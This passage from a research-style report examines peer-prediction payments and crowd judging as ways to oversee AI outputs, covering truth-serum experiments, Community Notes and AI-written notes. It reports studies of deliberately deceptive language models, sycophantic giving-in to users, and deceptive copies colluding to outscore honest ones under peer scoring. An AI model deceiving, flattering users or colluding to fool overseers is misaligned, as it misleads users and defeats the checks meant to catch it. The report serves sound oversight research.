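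Clearer explanations can reduce the problem. When Danz and colleagues gave students a calculator that combined the two chances, the bias towards 50% disappeared, although many false reports remained. The peer-betting experiment suggests that a simple enough payment can still work when it is fully explained. At the end, only about four of its 210 participants failed a question about the payments, and excluding them barely changed the results. In the Halloween game, 79% of people who tried the quiz on the rules eventually passed it.

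Participants understood the rules much less well in an experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, described in the 2024 review. They traded in markets that settled on their own closing price, as in Srinivasan and colleagues' proposal but without its other safeguards. These markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so most may not have noticed that the facts no longer decided who won. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, the methods with the strongest guarantees of honesty tend to be the most complicated. A developer may therefore have to choose between a payment that raters understand and one that is, in theory, harder to game.

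### Compared with a flat fee or an answer key

Peer payments sometimes improve on a flat fee, and in a few studies they have worked about as well as payments based on checking the facts. Roth and Rigol found that the farmers' reports were about equally accurate under both methods. The 2024 review describes a similar result from Karger and colleagues, who gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. One group received a flat fee, another was paid for accuracy, and a third was paid more the closer its forecasts were to those of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The second and third groups were significantly more accurate than the flat-fee group and did not differ significantly from each other.

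However, participants in the third group were trying to match experts rather than guess what people like themselves would say, which is close to having an answer key. A developer could copy this arrangement by having a small expert panel judge some outputs and paying ordinary raters when they match its judgments, much as traders in Buterin's proposal bet on a moderator's decisions.

A developer that can check some answers has little reason to rely on peer comparisons alone. It can mix answers with known errors into the raters' normal work and pay raters for catching them. Peer payments would then be needed only for questions with no answer key, such as whether a reply is kind or helpful. These are closer to the opinion questions on which the two registered reports found no benefit.

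Peer scores may still be useful for choosing raters, even if they don't change anyone's behavior. In Weaver and Prelec's experiment with 117 students, those with higher truth-serum scores were better at telling real items from invented ones (correlation 0.69). The three lowest scorers scored well below the rest and made some unlikely claims, including one who said they recognized an obscure brand of rum but not Jim Beam.

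None of these experiments had people judge a language model's outputs. The closest may be a 2011 study by Shaw and colleagues, described in the 2024 review, in which ordinary people judged the quality of content under several kinds of payment. Those who were told that a truth serum would reward honesty were more accurate than those paid under a proper scoring rule, but the study again tested the effect of telling people that honesty would be rewarded, not the effect of the payment formula itself.

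The tasks were also much easier than checking a chatbot's answer. In the peer-betting experiment, payments of typically 20 pence per guess were enough to get more students to count the zeros in a small grid. By the earlier estimate, getting someone to read an answer carefully would require stakes of about $19.

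## The same mechanisms with AI models as the crowd

Software can read an answer for much less money than a person can, so several teams have tried these payment schemes on crowds of language models. Scoring two models' answers to about 37,000 questions takes 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, according to Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. If renting the processor costs $2 an hour, that comes to less than half a cent per question, compared with $1.25 for five minutes of a careful rater's time in the earlier examples.

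Incentives are also easier to apply to models. Few players in the Halloween game worked out how to respond to their payments, but a model doesn't have to understand the formula. Training repeatedly makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The payment is only a number, so increasing it costs nothing. The proofs assume that participants act only to maximize their average payment, which is doubtful for people but a fair description of a model in training. However, the proofs show only that honesty is an equilibrium, not that training will reach it.

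### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts the others

In Qiu and colleagues' method, several models answer the same question. A separate model, which they call the expert even though it may know very little, estimates the probability that a second model would give the answer it gave. The expert does this once without help and once after reading the first model's answer. The first model's answer then earns

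ln P(second answer, given the first) − ln P(second answer)

and its total score adds up these amounts over the other models. Suppose the expert gives the second answer a 10% chance on its own and a 30% chance after reading the first. The first answer earns ln 3, or 1.10. If the first answer is misleading and lowers the estimate to 5%, it loses 0.69. Real answers run to hundreds of words, so the actual probabilities are tiny, but only their ratio matters.

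This differs from rewarding agreement. Someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes other people will make, but someone who doesn't understand it can't predict the correct solution. An informative answer can therefore score well even if the others disagree with it.

If all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different priors, but it needs a very large crowd. Suppose there are four possible answers, seeing one answer never changes the probability of another by more than a factor of 2.7, and no two models' probabilities differ by more than that factor. It would take nearly 1,500 models and as many experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1 points with 95% confidence. The main training experiment used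 four models and one expert, so this theorem does little to explain its results.

For that experiment, the researchers first trained a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They also had four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, answer questions, and scored the answers with an expert model about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Training the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs then recovered most of the lost accuracy. Scores from a model that simply judged the quality of each answer worked less well, even when that model was 50 times larger than the expert.

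The same training barely changed an ordinary Llama model, so the experiment shows that peer scores can repair deliberate damage, but not that they can make a normal model more truthful. The group producing the scores also had an honest majority, with three honest copies out of four.

Peer prediction's advantage over direct judging is clearest when the overseer is much weaker than the models it oversees. A model asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it worked better as the gap grew. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the overseer to a juror. A knowledgeable juror can work out the answer alone, but one who knows less has to rely on testimony, so a false statement does more damage to their predictions and brings the witness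 a larger penalty.

But these results are averages over many questions. On a single question, an honest answer outscored a deceptive one from the same model between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on which models filled each role. That may be enough to rank two versions of a model or to train one, but it is a weak basis for blocking an individual answer.

The scores are also better at exposing deception than honest mistakes. Their correlation with whether an answer was correct peaked at 0.19, with an expert of half a billion parameters, and fell to −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Averaged by subject, the scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02), and on general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56). Developers need the method less in mathematics, where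 programs can already check many answers.

Collusion is the main unsolved problem. The proofs cover only a model that deceives alone. In one test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest copies, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher. Deception was less successful with a much smaller expert, where results were mixed only when three of the four copies were deceptive. Copies of one model can deceive in the same way without any contact because they have the same training, whereas human colluders have to find each other and agree on a plan.

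### Training a model to resist a user's opinion

Mytsyk and colleagues build the crowd from a single model. For each true-or-false question, the model writes 64 answers to the same prompt, each with a prediction of how common "true" will be. The prompt includes an opinion from the user. The researchers score the answers with the Bayesian truth serum, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

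Suppose the user insists that a true statement is false, and only 16 of the model's 64 answers still say "true". If every answer comes with a prediction that 15% will say "true", then "true" is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.25/0.15) = 0.51, while "false" scores −0.13. Training then favours the minority answer. But if the predictions are all 40%, "true" scores −0.47 and "false" scores 0.22, so training makes the model more likely to give in. The method therefore depends on the model first learning to predict its own answers. In most of the runs, the model became more likely to give in to the user before it became less likely to.

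The main test used 100 questions and SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Adding the user's opinion changed 23% of the answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the pressure fell by two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The researchers ran this once, and it didn't work as well on other models. Three of the four others barely changed on the same test, although one had little room to improve. The fourth, Phi-3, began giving the same answer whether or not the prompt included the user's opinion, so the researchers used an earlier version instead, chosen using the correct answers. The results were more consistent in longer conversations, where a user pushed back over five turns. All five models held their position for longer after training, and the improvement was statistically significant for three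 of them.

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained SmolLM3 with other rewards. These are the changes in percentage points on the same 100 questions:

| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Its information score alone | +24 | −29 |
| Its prediction score alone | −14 | +11 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
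| Robust truth serum with a fixed budget | 0 | −5 |
| Matching the correct answer | −18 | +17 |

The peer truth serum doesn't require predictions. It rewards an answer for matching another one, and gives a larger reward if that answer has been rare in the past. Witkowski and Parkes's robust version, which guarantees honesty in groups as small as three, did worse than either of these, so its stronger proof of honesty didn't lead to a more honest model. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the extra reward for rare answers is what matters, because it lets a few honest responses stand out from a group that is going along with the user.

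They offer this only as a conjecture, and the table gives a good reason for caution. Rewarding the prediction score alone worked nearly as well as the full serum, even though that score doesn't depend on the answer, and nobody knows why. The robust version's scores are also noisier, because each depends on two other responses instead of all 64.

A developer with an answer key would have little need for the serum, because fine-tuning on invented user opinions paired with correct answers cut the changed answers to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation. The serum also can't correct a model's mistaken beliefs because, as Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge, their reward favours whatever the model already believes.

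### Models that judge and bet

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three small models judge another model's answers. The judges' reward, like those that subtract agreement on different outputs, gives nothing for agreeing out of habit. For each pair of judges, the software multiplies the number of answers both called correct by the number both called wrong, then subtracts the number only the first called correct times the number only the second called correct. If two judges agree that two answers are correct and two are wrong, the result is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. If one of them calls everything correct, the result is zero. The reward is the product of the results from two separate batches of answers.

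After ten rounds of adjusting the judges towards higher payments, their majority verdict was right on 71% of questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The best of the other methods scored 60%, and the strongest judge alone had scored 63%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18% to 23%, still below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The three judges also became more alike, with their individual MMLU scores starting 20 points apart and ending within a point of each other. This may make later mistakes harder to catch by comparing the judges.

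The proof assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. Chen and colleagues argue that this holds because the models run separately. But models that run separately can still make the same mistake if they learned it from the same faulty training data.

Betting can decide how much weight each model gets. In the scheme that Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose, each model states a probability and a wager. Its payment is

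w × (own score − others' score − c × w)

where w is the wager, c is a constant, and the scores come from a proper scoring rule. The best wager is the model's expected advantage over the others divided by 2c. With c at 1, a model that expects to beat the others by 0.2 should bet 0.1, and one that expects to do worse should bet nothing. The combined forecast weights each model by its wager, so a model that knows it is out of its depth drops out. Stating an honest probability is best whatever the others do.

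In tests on multiple-choice and forecasting questions, this scheme matched methods that give a central system access to every model's internal workings. It is an alternative to weighting raters by their track records, but it still requires ground truth, at least while the models learn how much to bet, because the payments depend on the true outcome.

### When the whole crowd makes the same mistake

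In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether pooling answers helps when nobody trains the models and no program can check the answers. For each question, they drew 25 answers from each of five models, giving 125 votes. They combined these in five ways: a majority vote, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. Across questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, no rule consistently beat a single answer.

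The factual questions are probably the fairest of these tests. Voting raised one model's accuracy on them from 74% to 80% and another's from 75% to 77%, and left the other three unchanged. On the 100 questions about future events, every rule performed at about chance, but so did the individual models, so there may have been no knowledge to pool. On the common-sense questions, three of the four models tested were right 52–65% of the time on average, yet their majority votes were right only 28–41% of the time. This would require a model to be fairly evenly split on most of the questions its majority vote got wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that a model's majority answer to these questions almost never changed when the researchers increased the randomness.

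The surprisingly popular rule failed most clearly on 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems, where its answer was wrong 80% of the time. (An appendix to the paper reports large gains from the rule on this benchmark, but the results for individual models, with accuracies of 8–29%, support the main text.) This may be largely because the benchmark's creators kept only questions that leading models of the time had got wrong, which later models with similar training were likely to get wrong too. The result still matters for oversight, because the answers that most need checking are also ones that a model got wrong.

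There is direct evidence that models share errors. When more than one model got a problem wrong on a mathematics benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. In the same study, models had to choose A, B, C or D in response to 10,000 random strings of characters. Some pairs agreed more often than chance, with chance-corrected agreement as high as 0.35. If errors on real questions were correlated that strongly, the earlier formula implies that any number of models would be worth at most about three independent ones.

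The random strings are weaker evidence than the mathematics problems. Two models might agree because both pick a letter that appears in the string, a habit that wouldn't necessarily lead to shared mistakes about medicine. The researchers didn't give the strings to people, who might also have picked letters that way.

The later conference version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, suggests treating agreement between models as a possible warning that a question needs more checking. But agreement alone would be a poor warning, because models also agree on most easy questions they get right.

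### Rewarding answers and choosing between them

Peer scores made models more truthful in two studies, while pooling achieved almost nothing in a third, but the studies used the crowd for different purposes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used pooling to look for correct answers that a single attempt would miss, which requires some of the models to have information that the others lack. In the experiment on users' opinions, SmolLM3 already answered most questions correctly when nobody pressed it. Llama, after its training in deception, likewise had information that its answers didn't reflect. In both cases, the reward only had to bring the model's answers into line with information it already had.

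Training can also tolerate a much noisier signal. If an honest answer outscores a deceptive one 70% of the time, a developer who uses the score to choose between two answers will publish the deceptive one 30% of the time. Over 120,000 training pairs, the same score favours the honest answer in 84,000 and the deceptive one in 36,000, so training clearly favours honesty overall. A mistake that all the models share doesn't average out, because the score is likely to favour it in every pair where it appears.

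The experiment with three judges is harder to reconcile with the negative results, because it improved accuracy on questions of fact by using a majority vote. One difference is that its judges began with very different levels of skill, which leaves more room for the weak ones to learn from the strong one. The gain on the graduate-level science questions, where all the judges were weak, was also less than half the gain on MMLU.

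For oversight, this suggests using peer scores to train a model to report what it believes, and finding another way to check whether those beliefs are true. Peer scores would be much less useful for deciding whether to release a particular answer, especially if the crowd consists of models closely related to the one that wrote it.

### People and models judging the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of crowd directly. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. A judge chose between the claims before and after reading the debate. The human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. To match this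 balance, the researchers gave half of the AI judges a false belief in their instructions. They also tested AI judges with no planted beliefs.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Group of people, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Group of people, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, planted beliefs | 52.3% | 50.8% |
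| Three copies of it, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no planted beliefs | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2, no planted beliefs | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no planted beliefs | 92.9% | 96.0% |

People learned more from the debates, but the models without planted beliefs were far more accurate both before and after. A developer who only wanted the right answers to these questions would have done better to ask Gemini than any of the groups of people. People's greater ability to learn from debates would matter more on questions where the judge doesn't already know the answer, since only the arguments could then help. The experiment can't show how AI judges would do on such questions, because a model with a planted false belief is different from one that doesn't know the answer. The model with the planted belief had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view but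 to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, and some models may have given more weight to the first part.

Most of the human groups' improvement came from the debate, not the pooling. In the combined judgments from the debate and discussion experiments, individuals were right about 61% of the time after reading the arguments. If their errors were independent, a majority of three such people would be right about 67% of the time, but the groups achieved 62.5%. People who read the same two arguments may well make the same mistakes, as models do. Weighting votes by confidence helped a little more, probably because people's confidence was related to their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. However, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct.

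Discussion after the debate didn't improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. For the models, its effect depended on the makeup of the panel. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 tended to switch to the majority's answer, and in panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it more often (26% of the time) than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (18%). In panels that mixed models from several companies, these figures were roughly reversed. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell from 51% to 48%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models. Carro and colleagues didn't test simple voting in mixed panels, which would have taken less computation than discussion.

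### What people add

A crowd made up entirely of models draws on human judgment only through the models' training. It has no access to what a particular user wanted, or to what has happened to that user since. For example, Wen and colleagues invented a judge who liked poems that mentioned the sun, a preference that no amount of agreement between models would reveal. If raters hold authority because they represent the people affected, as in one of Coyne's three roles, a model's prediction of their verdict can't replace asking them, even if it is accurate.

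Models also lack an outside check on what their answers mean. On yes/no questions, the truth serum gives the same reward to a group that reverses every answer as to an honest group. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on an ordinary model starting out close to honest, so that training would have to pass through less rewarded behavior before the model learned to reverse every answer. That is reasonable for a model that begins honest, but for one that has already learned to deceive, a developer would want some answers that people have checked.

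If people check just 300 randomly chosen answers that the models approved and find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among approved answers is below 1%. With one rater spending five minutes on each answer at $15 an hour, this would cost $375. But the 1% limit doesn't cover mistakes that look right to both the models and the rater.

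## Crowds that already judge machine output in use

Before chatbots could hold a conversation on their own, researchers tried having a crowd of people reply to users. The first difficulty was getting people there in time, since recruiting workers on Mechanical Turk took from twenty seconds to twenty minutes. In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) paid workers half a cent to one cent a minute to stay on call. Workers could do other jobs in the meantime, and their browsers sounded a chime when a request arrived. Among those who had been waiting for less than ten minutes, about half responded within two seconds, though roughly 15% never came back. One application let users ask which of two outfits, fonts or sentences was better, and it returned five votes in five to seven seconds.

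Recalling workers just before a task arrived cut the median delay to half a second, as Bernstein, Karger and Miller (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, found. They also worked out how many people a system has to keep waiting. If it keeps c places on call, and ρ tasks arrive on average in the time it takes to recruit a replacement, the chance that a new task finds nobody free is

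π(c) = (ρ^c / c!) / Σ (ρ^i / i!), summed from i = 0 to i = c

If a task arrives every twelve seconds and recruiting a replacement worker takes six, the ratio ρ is 0.5. With places for two waiting workers, nobody is free for 7.7% of tasks, and with places for three, the figure falls to 1.3%. Keeping workers waiting is cheap, at about 30 cents an hour each, but the judging itself becomes expensive. If a chatbot gives ten answers a second, and ten raters each spend two minutes on every answer, 12,000 people have to be at work at any moment.

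### Voting on replies during a conversation

Judging a chat reply takes longer than choosing between two fonts because the judge has to read the conversation. In Chorus, a chat assistant that opened to the public in May 2016, workers proposed replies to the user's message and voted on each other's proposals, and the user received any reply that 40% of the workers present supported. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2017) reports on Chorus's first month, in which 59 people held 320 conversations. The first reply took 72 seconds on average, and each conversation cost about $5. A cheaper version cost $2.29 per conversation but took 110 seconds to give the first reply. *Too Slow to Be Useful?* (2022) gives Chorus's average response time as 88 seconds and points out that a voice assistant has to answer within a few seconds.

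The voting mostly worked, but it had two weaknesses that any live panel might share. To save time, Chorus skipped the vote when only one or two workers had arrived, so malicious workers could send messages unchecked. Workers also earned points for every vote, and a few approved almost everything, so users sometimes received many messages at once.

Its successor, *Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018), let chatbots propose replies too. An approving vote counted as 1 and a disapproving vote as −0.5, and a reply went out when its total reached 0.4 times the number of workers present. Chatbots wrote about 12% of the replies that users received, and the average cost of a message fell from 21 cents to 14. Outside raters gave conversations with automated replies similar scores for satisfaction but somewhat lower ones for clarity (3.7 against 4.0 out of 5).

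At first, the chatbot with the highest approval rate ignored the conversation and picked a stock phrase at random, such as a request for more details. Workers approved 42% of its suggestions, compared with 31–33% for the other three chatbots. A suggestion needed only one human vote at that stage, which favours replies that are hard to object to. When Huang and colleagues raised the requirement to two votes, a chatbot that reused relevant answers from old conversations had the highest approval rate.

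### Notes that need support from both sides

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), is probably the largest system in which people decide whether machine-written text reaches the public. Volunteers write short, sourced notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, but only people can rate them. The public sees a note under the post only if its ratings are good enough.

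X doesn't use a majority vote for this. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that predicts each rating, where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u, the rater term, is how generous this rater is compared with others.
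- i_n, the note term, is how helpful raters find this note once the formula has allowed for everything else.
- f_u × f_n, the viewpoint product, is high when the note suits the rater's point of view.

An algorithm chooses all these numbers together so that the predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. It infers each rater's viewpoint, f_u, from the notes they have liked and disliked; X doesn't ask raters about their politics. In practice, f_u corresponds closely to the political divide between left and right. A note appears when its own term, i_n, is high enough.

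Suppose 70 left-leaning raters (f_u = −1) and 30 right-leaning ones (f_u = +1) rate two notes, and that μ + i_u is 0.5 for everyone:

| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | All raters who approve | f_n | Note term i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 70% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |

A majority vote would show both notes. But viewpoint alone explains note A's ratings, since the formula gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Note A's note term is therefore zero, and would stay zero even if another thousand left-leaning raters approved. With any cutoff between 0 and 0.2, only note B appears.

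The real algorithm also penalizes large values, which pulls the note term towards zero when there are few ratings. If the penalty had the same weight as ten ratings, Note B would score 0.18 with 100 ratings but only 0.1 with ten.

### How well AI-written notes do

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether a post needed a note, and published 1,614 notes. They used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters to compare these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same set of posts.

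Raters on the left, right and centre all called the AI notes helpful more often than the human ones. Centrists rated the AI notes about 0.1 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, and Li and Bakker's fitted equation implies that raters well to the right would prefer the human notes.

Even so, only 13.1% of the AI notes appeared publicly, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to the AI notes arriving late. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write about it immediately. When a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first about two-thirds of the time. Late notes collect fewer ratings (a median of 22 for AI notes and 51 for human ones), and the penalty keeps their scores down.

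To test this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. The AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many notes of each kind would have appeared was not statistically significant. The explanation is plausible, but the difference in quality also looks small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings matched 71% of the time.

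R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026) found that 18.0% of AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026 appeared, against 8.9% of human notes. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Bakker's finding, because R Street counted all human notes, including those on obscure posts that few people would ever rate, while Li and Bakker compared notes on posts that their AI had selected.

R Street also calculated a success rate for notes that reached a verdict of either helpful or not helpful, which was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. Only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human notes reached a verdict, because the rest had too few ratings or mostly one-sided support. A developer that used such a system to approve chatbot answers would have to decide what to do with the many answers that didn't get a verdict.

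The median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. About three-quarters of verdicts came within 15 hours, but one in ten took nearly two days. AI notes received 304 ratings for every one published, and human notes received 908. At R Street's estimate of a minute and a half per rating, each published AI note took 7.6 hours of volunteers' time, which would cost $114 at $15 an hour.

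### When raters are the scarce resource

AI systems can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them, so X sets each AI writer's daily limit according to its record. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the program, describes the rule. An AI's score is its published notes minus its rejected notes, divided by all its notes except recent ones that few people have rated. An AI that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500. If raters reject eight of an AI's last ten notes that reached a verdict, its limit falls to two a day. The rule gives the operator a reason not to waste raters' time, and a developer could use a similar one for competing models.

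In June 2026, X's own AI writer wrote 52% of the notes that appeared while using 22% of the ratings. It needs relatively few ratings because it discards most of its work before anyone sees it. In four weeks, the largest of its four main sources supplied 682,889 posts, and a model that predicts which posts will end up with a published note kept 17% of them. The AI drafted notes on 76,787 posts, and further models rejected most of those drafts. People received notes on 8,981 posts, and notes appeared on 946 of those.

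X can measure what this kind of filtering misses, because people write notes independently. The first model had discarded about a quarter of the posts in this source that eventually carried a published human note. A developer filtering chatbot answers would have no such volunteers, so it would have to randomly check the answers that its filter passed.

X has also tried letting raters improve notes, not just accept or reject them. In Collaborative Notes, which began in February 2026, the chatbot Grok drafts a note, and raters can suggest changes for the next version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions. The notes improved, and Grok adopted criticisms of sources far more often than raters' value judgments. Yet only 1.8% of these notes appeared, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human-written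 ones.

The main reason seems to be a shortage of raters. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters, but in practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear. Each new version also starts with no ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version returned to rate the second. A chatbot that rewrote its answer after every objection would have the same problem, because the panel would have approved a text that no longer existed.

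### Training a model on the ratings

Li and colleagues, several of whom also work on Community Notes, proposed using the ratings to train the AI writers. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. It works like RLHF, but with a different reward:

1. A reward model learns to predict how people with various viewpoints would rate a new note.
2. The developer combines these simulated ratings with the formula above to estimate the note term.
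3. Training makes notes with a high estimated term more likely.

In the earlier example, a reward based on average approval would score notes A and B equally, because 70% of raters liked each. The new reward would be 0 for A and 0.2 for B. A model trained this way should learn to avoid pleasing one side at the other's expense, whichever side supplies more raters. Li and colleagues expect that the model would also tend to write safe, bland notes, and they suggest adding a reward for trying something new.

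X has partly put this into practice. One of the two models behind its AI writer was further trained on what people had found helpful, and another was trained to predict whether raters will approve a draft. A third model, the simplest, checks incoming ratings every minute and can delete a note after only three or four ratings if it predicts with enough confidence that the note will fail. According to Miller and colleagues, the deletions save raters' time. They also mean that, for some notes, a prediction based on as few as three ratings replaces the crowd's final verdict.

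### Does "helpful" mean accurate?

The best evidence that raters usually favor accurate notes is a 2024 study by Allen and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But any careful writer can find authoritative sources on vaccines, and the study predates AI writers that have learned from raters' preferences.

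The formula removes mistakes that go with a viewpoint, such as believing a flattering story about one's own party, but it doesn't test accuracy. If people on both sides make the same mistake, the viewpoint product can't account for it, so the mistake raises the note term. Suppose 90% of left-leaning and 90% of right-leaning raters approve a confident note that gives the wrong dose of a medicine. Its note term would be 0.4, twice that of note B. Of the sources of correlated errors discussed earlier, the method addresses only shared viewpoint.

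Raters' reasons for how they rated Li and Bakker's notes also suggest that they judge helpfulness by more than accuracy. They were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them biased or argumentative. But when they criticized a note, they called it incorrect about equally often whether an AI (24.0%) or a person (22.6%) had written it. The AI notes' advantage therefore seems to have come from sourcing and tone. Their most distinctive fault was being unnecessary. R Street gives the example of notes that corrected jokes.

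The rule also errs in the other direction, because a true note doesn't appear if one side refuses to accept it. In R Street's data, only 5.7% of human-written notes on politics appeared, a lower share than for human-written notes overall. The absence of a note is therefore very weak evidence that a post is accurate. For a chatbot, the same rule would be a reasonable way to choose the wording of an answer about abortion, but a poor way to decide whether it may state an unpopular fact.

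### Organized raters

The formula gives some protection against coordinated rating. Extra approval from the side that already likes a note doesn't help the note. Someone who rates every note unhelpful gets a low rater term, so the formula already predicts their next bad rating, and that rating has little effect. R Street describes another safeguard, a filter that blocks notes whose early ratings are sharply divided by viewpoint, even if most of those ratings are positive. AI writers need an account with a verified phone number and email address, and they can't use an account that already belongs to a contributor.

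Hiding a good note looks easier than promoting a bad one. Suppose ten people on each side have rated a note, seven on each side approve, and the cutoff is 0.15. Ignoring the penalty, the note's term is 0.2. Two hostile ratings from either side lower it to 0.14, which hides the note. Now suppose everyone on one side approves of a different note and everyone on the other side rejects it. To get this second note published, attackers would need five accounts with a history of voting with the side that rejects it. Building that history takes patience, but the code and the ratings are public, so attackers could rehearse on their own computers.

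There is less evidence of actual attacks on the system than of its vulnerability to them. De and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Truong and others as showing that biased raters can manipulate the system, and a 2026 study by Nudo and others as showing that a very active minority can make a note's score unstable. Neither finding shows that a campaign has changed what X's users saw. Collaborative notes may be especially vulnerable to a very active minority, since their raters are more polarized than other raters and had rated almost four times as many notes on average.

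R Street worries more about the writers, warning that a few operators, most of them anonymous, could give the notes a consistent slant. By June 2026 the largest operator was X's own. Raters can reject a slanted note, but they can't approve a correction that nobody has proposed, so human writers still matter. That June, 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI proposal.

### What these speeds allow

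Five people can choose between two sentences in about six seconds, but Chorus took over a minute to produce a reply that a few workers had read and approved. That is slow for a conversation, though faster than betting on every token. Volunteers checking a disputed claim against sources could realistically take six hours. Hardly anyone would wait that long for a chatbot's reply, but the delay might be acceptable before publishing a report or changing a company's software.

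Correcting a post after it is published works well on X because most posts keep reaching new readers. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who may have acted on it long before the crowd judges it. The correction could still help if the developer applied it to later answers to the same question.

Having people check only some outputs is more practical. X's AI writer submitted notes on 1.3% of the posts in its largest source. If a filter selected chatbot answers at about the same rate, people would spend about 4,400 hours rating for every million answers, instead of the 333,000 estimated earlier. At $15 an hour, that would cost $66,000.

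A six-hour delay is not a problem for training, and the resulting reward model can then be used in place of the crowd. There are plenty of ratings to learn from, as AI-written notes alone received 1.7 million in the seven months that R Street studied.

An early stand-in of this kind, however, missed most of the bad replies. For Evorus, Huang and colleagues trained a model to predict workers' votes, using 1,682 messages the crowd had approved and 674 it had voted down. In tests, the model recognized 98% of the approved messages but only 13% of the rejected ones. They therefore let it vote for a reply but never against one, and its vote counted only if at least one person agreed. Modern models would surely do better, but the shortage of bad examples gets worse as outputs improve. A developer that wants a model to reject outputs in the crowd's place may need its raters to spend most of their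 time looking for failures.

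## How participants can manipulate the signal

Some participants care more about the verdict than about their pay. A company may want its model to outrank a rival's, a political group may want a chatbot to produce answers that favor its views, and a scammer may want a harmful answer to reach its reader. Their methods depend on whether they control money, many accounts, a group that acts together, or the process that settles bets. A rater with none of these can still exaggerate a preference to steer the model.

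### Buying the price

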